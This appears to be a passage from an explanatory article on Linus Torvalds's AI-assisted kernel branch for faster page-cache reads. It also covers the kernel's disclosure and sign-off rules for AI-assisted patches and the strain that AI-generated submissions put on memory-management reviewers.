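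Mainline gained a speedup for programs that use many files at about the time the press was covering Torvalds's branch. According to Kernel Dispatch's summary for 19–20 October, the kernel can now handle more open() calls per second. A program calls open() to get access to a file before reading it. Torvalds's October series concerns the read() calls that follow, and neither change depends on the other. A program that opens thousands of small files might benefit from the faster open() and gain almost nothing from Torvalds's patches, which would be more useful to a program that opens one file and reads it millions of times.

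The other change is closer to Torvalds's work. The 7.3 memory-management pull included a series by Chi Zhiling, "mm/filemap: reduce unnecessary xarray lookups", which Morton described as a small speedup in the page cache's read code. The series avoids some lookups in the xarray, the tree the kernel uses to find a file's folios, but it doesn't remove the reference count or delay the freeing of memory.

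Chi's improvement was already in 7.3-rc1, and Torvalds built his branch on 7.3-rc6. His baseline was probably 7.3-rc6 without the new patches. If so, both sides of his comparison included Chi's improvement, and the threefold gain came on top of it.

### What Torvalds said he intended

Torvalds has not announced a plan to merge the series. PCWPlus writes that he recently decided to tackle the problem in earnest after his 2024 draft, but it does not quote him on what should happen to the code.

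In the commit, Torvalds listed faults and asked for comments, which took more work than a private test of Claude Code would need. But he also gave the branch a name ending in "with-llm", short for "with a large language model", which makes the tool part of the experiment. He may have wanted to learn whether delayed freeing was practical and how well an AI could write it, without having decided to pursue either.

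Torvalds's remarks from 2025 don't settle whether the patches were merged either. He was interested in freeing folios under RCU but did not commit to it. He was also reluctant to push Shutsemau's patch, but that patch had a different design.

If he does want to merge the series, it may have to change considerably. Developers could accept delayed freeing first and add the faster reads later. They could also use the branch as a demonstration and write a new version by hand. In either case, searching mainline for the eight original commits would find nothing, even if the idea had been merged.

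### The kernel's rules on AI-assisted patches

Linux accepts code written with AI tools, but a person has to submit it. According to the kernel's documentation on AI coding assistants, that person must review the code, make sure its licence is compatible with the kernel's, and take full responsibility for it. Developers should also name the tool on a line that starts with "Assisted-by".

The submitter also adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to contribute the code under the kernel's licence. All kernel patches have needed this line since long before language models. An AI tool may not add it, because only a person can legally make that certification.

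The two lines appear together at the end of a commit message. For example, the message for a June 2026 fix to the Minix file system lists Claude Opus 4.8 as the assistant and includes the sign-off of the developer who sent it. Reviewers can use these lines to see how the patch came about and whom to ask when it breaks.

Torvalds's disclosure lists what Claude Code produced, so it is more informative than the standard "Assisted-by" line, which would look the same if the tool had only suggested a variable name. *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug* (Prakash, 2026) describes a similarly small code change. In August, Torvalds started a machine 18 times while tracking down a bug with AI help, and the fix was a single line.

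Rudra and Linuxiac report the disclosure but don't mention whether the October commit has either of the formal lines. That may not matter yet, because the rules apply to submitted code and a personal branch is not a submission. Before the series could go through Morton's tree, Torvalds would have to sign it off like any other contributor, vouching for code he had directed but mostly not written.

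Review by others is more important because Torvalds is both the patches' author and the person who decides what enters mainline. Claude Code's review of its own work can't replace an independent check, so that check has to come from the memory-management developers.

### The dispute over AI-written code

Tom's Hardware reports that kernel developers for and against AI kept bickering after Torvalds published the branch. No named developer is known to have objected to this series because an AI wrote it, so the objections below are about AI-written patches in general.

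The most concrete one is about reviewers' time. In November, a reviewer of memory-management patches stepped down over what many developers call AI slop, meaning careless machine-written submissions that take longer to check than to produce. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes the reviewer as saying that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much". The headline also lists the number of submissions and a shortage of people to handle them as reasons. Nothing links the resignation to Torvalds's branch, but his patches would need review from the same group.

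The October series is not slop in this sense, because Torvalds has worked on this slowdown since 2024, published the known faults along with the code, and has not, as far as is known, submitted the series for review. Part of the complaint still applies. A reviewer would have to trace every way a folio can leave the page cache and confirm that each one waits for the grace period. This takes about as long whether Torvalds wrote the patches by hand or Claude Code produced them in an afternoon.

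In his Prague talk, Torvalds said that he really liked using AI and that it was improving the kernel's code, but he agreed that the load on maintainers had become a real problem. His response is to treat AI as a tool like any other. *Malgré les réticences, Linus Torvalds publie son premier correctif* places the October patches within this policy of encouraging AI coding tools as simple instruments. The policy allows developers to use AI but doesn't give reviewers any more time.

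Torvalds was slightly more hopeful a month later. He wrote in the rc2 announcement that AI had again driven many of the fixes and that everyone could now "just take it for granted". Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, had told him that fixes there were now arriving faster than new bug reports. Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point. Bug fixes are also often a few lines long and easy to test, so this improvement is weak evidence about whether reviewers could cope with a redesign of how the kernel frees memory.

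Memory-management developers already act on what AI tools find. In his 7.3 message, Morton credits Sashiko with identifying bugs in DAMON, which monitors how programs use memory. Sashiko is the site whose AI review raised the race in Gladyshev's series. It is consistent to welcome AI reviews and still be wary of AI patches, because a false alarm in a review wastes some of a developer's time, while an uncaught mistake in generated code could leak data or crash machines.

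Readers of the Linux.org.ru report discussed who is responsible for the code. One liked the words "under my direction" in Torvalds's disclosure because they make clear who answers for it. Another replied that nobody does, since the licence gives users no guarantee. Both are right. The licence limits what users can demand from the developers, no matter who or what wrote the code, but developers still answer to one another for what they sign off, and under the kernel's rules Torvalds could not shift responsibility for a bug in this series to Claude Code.
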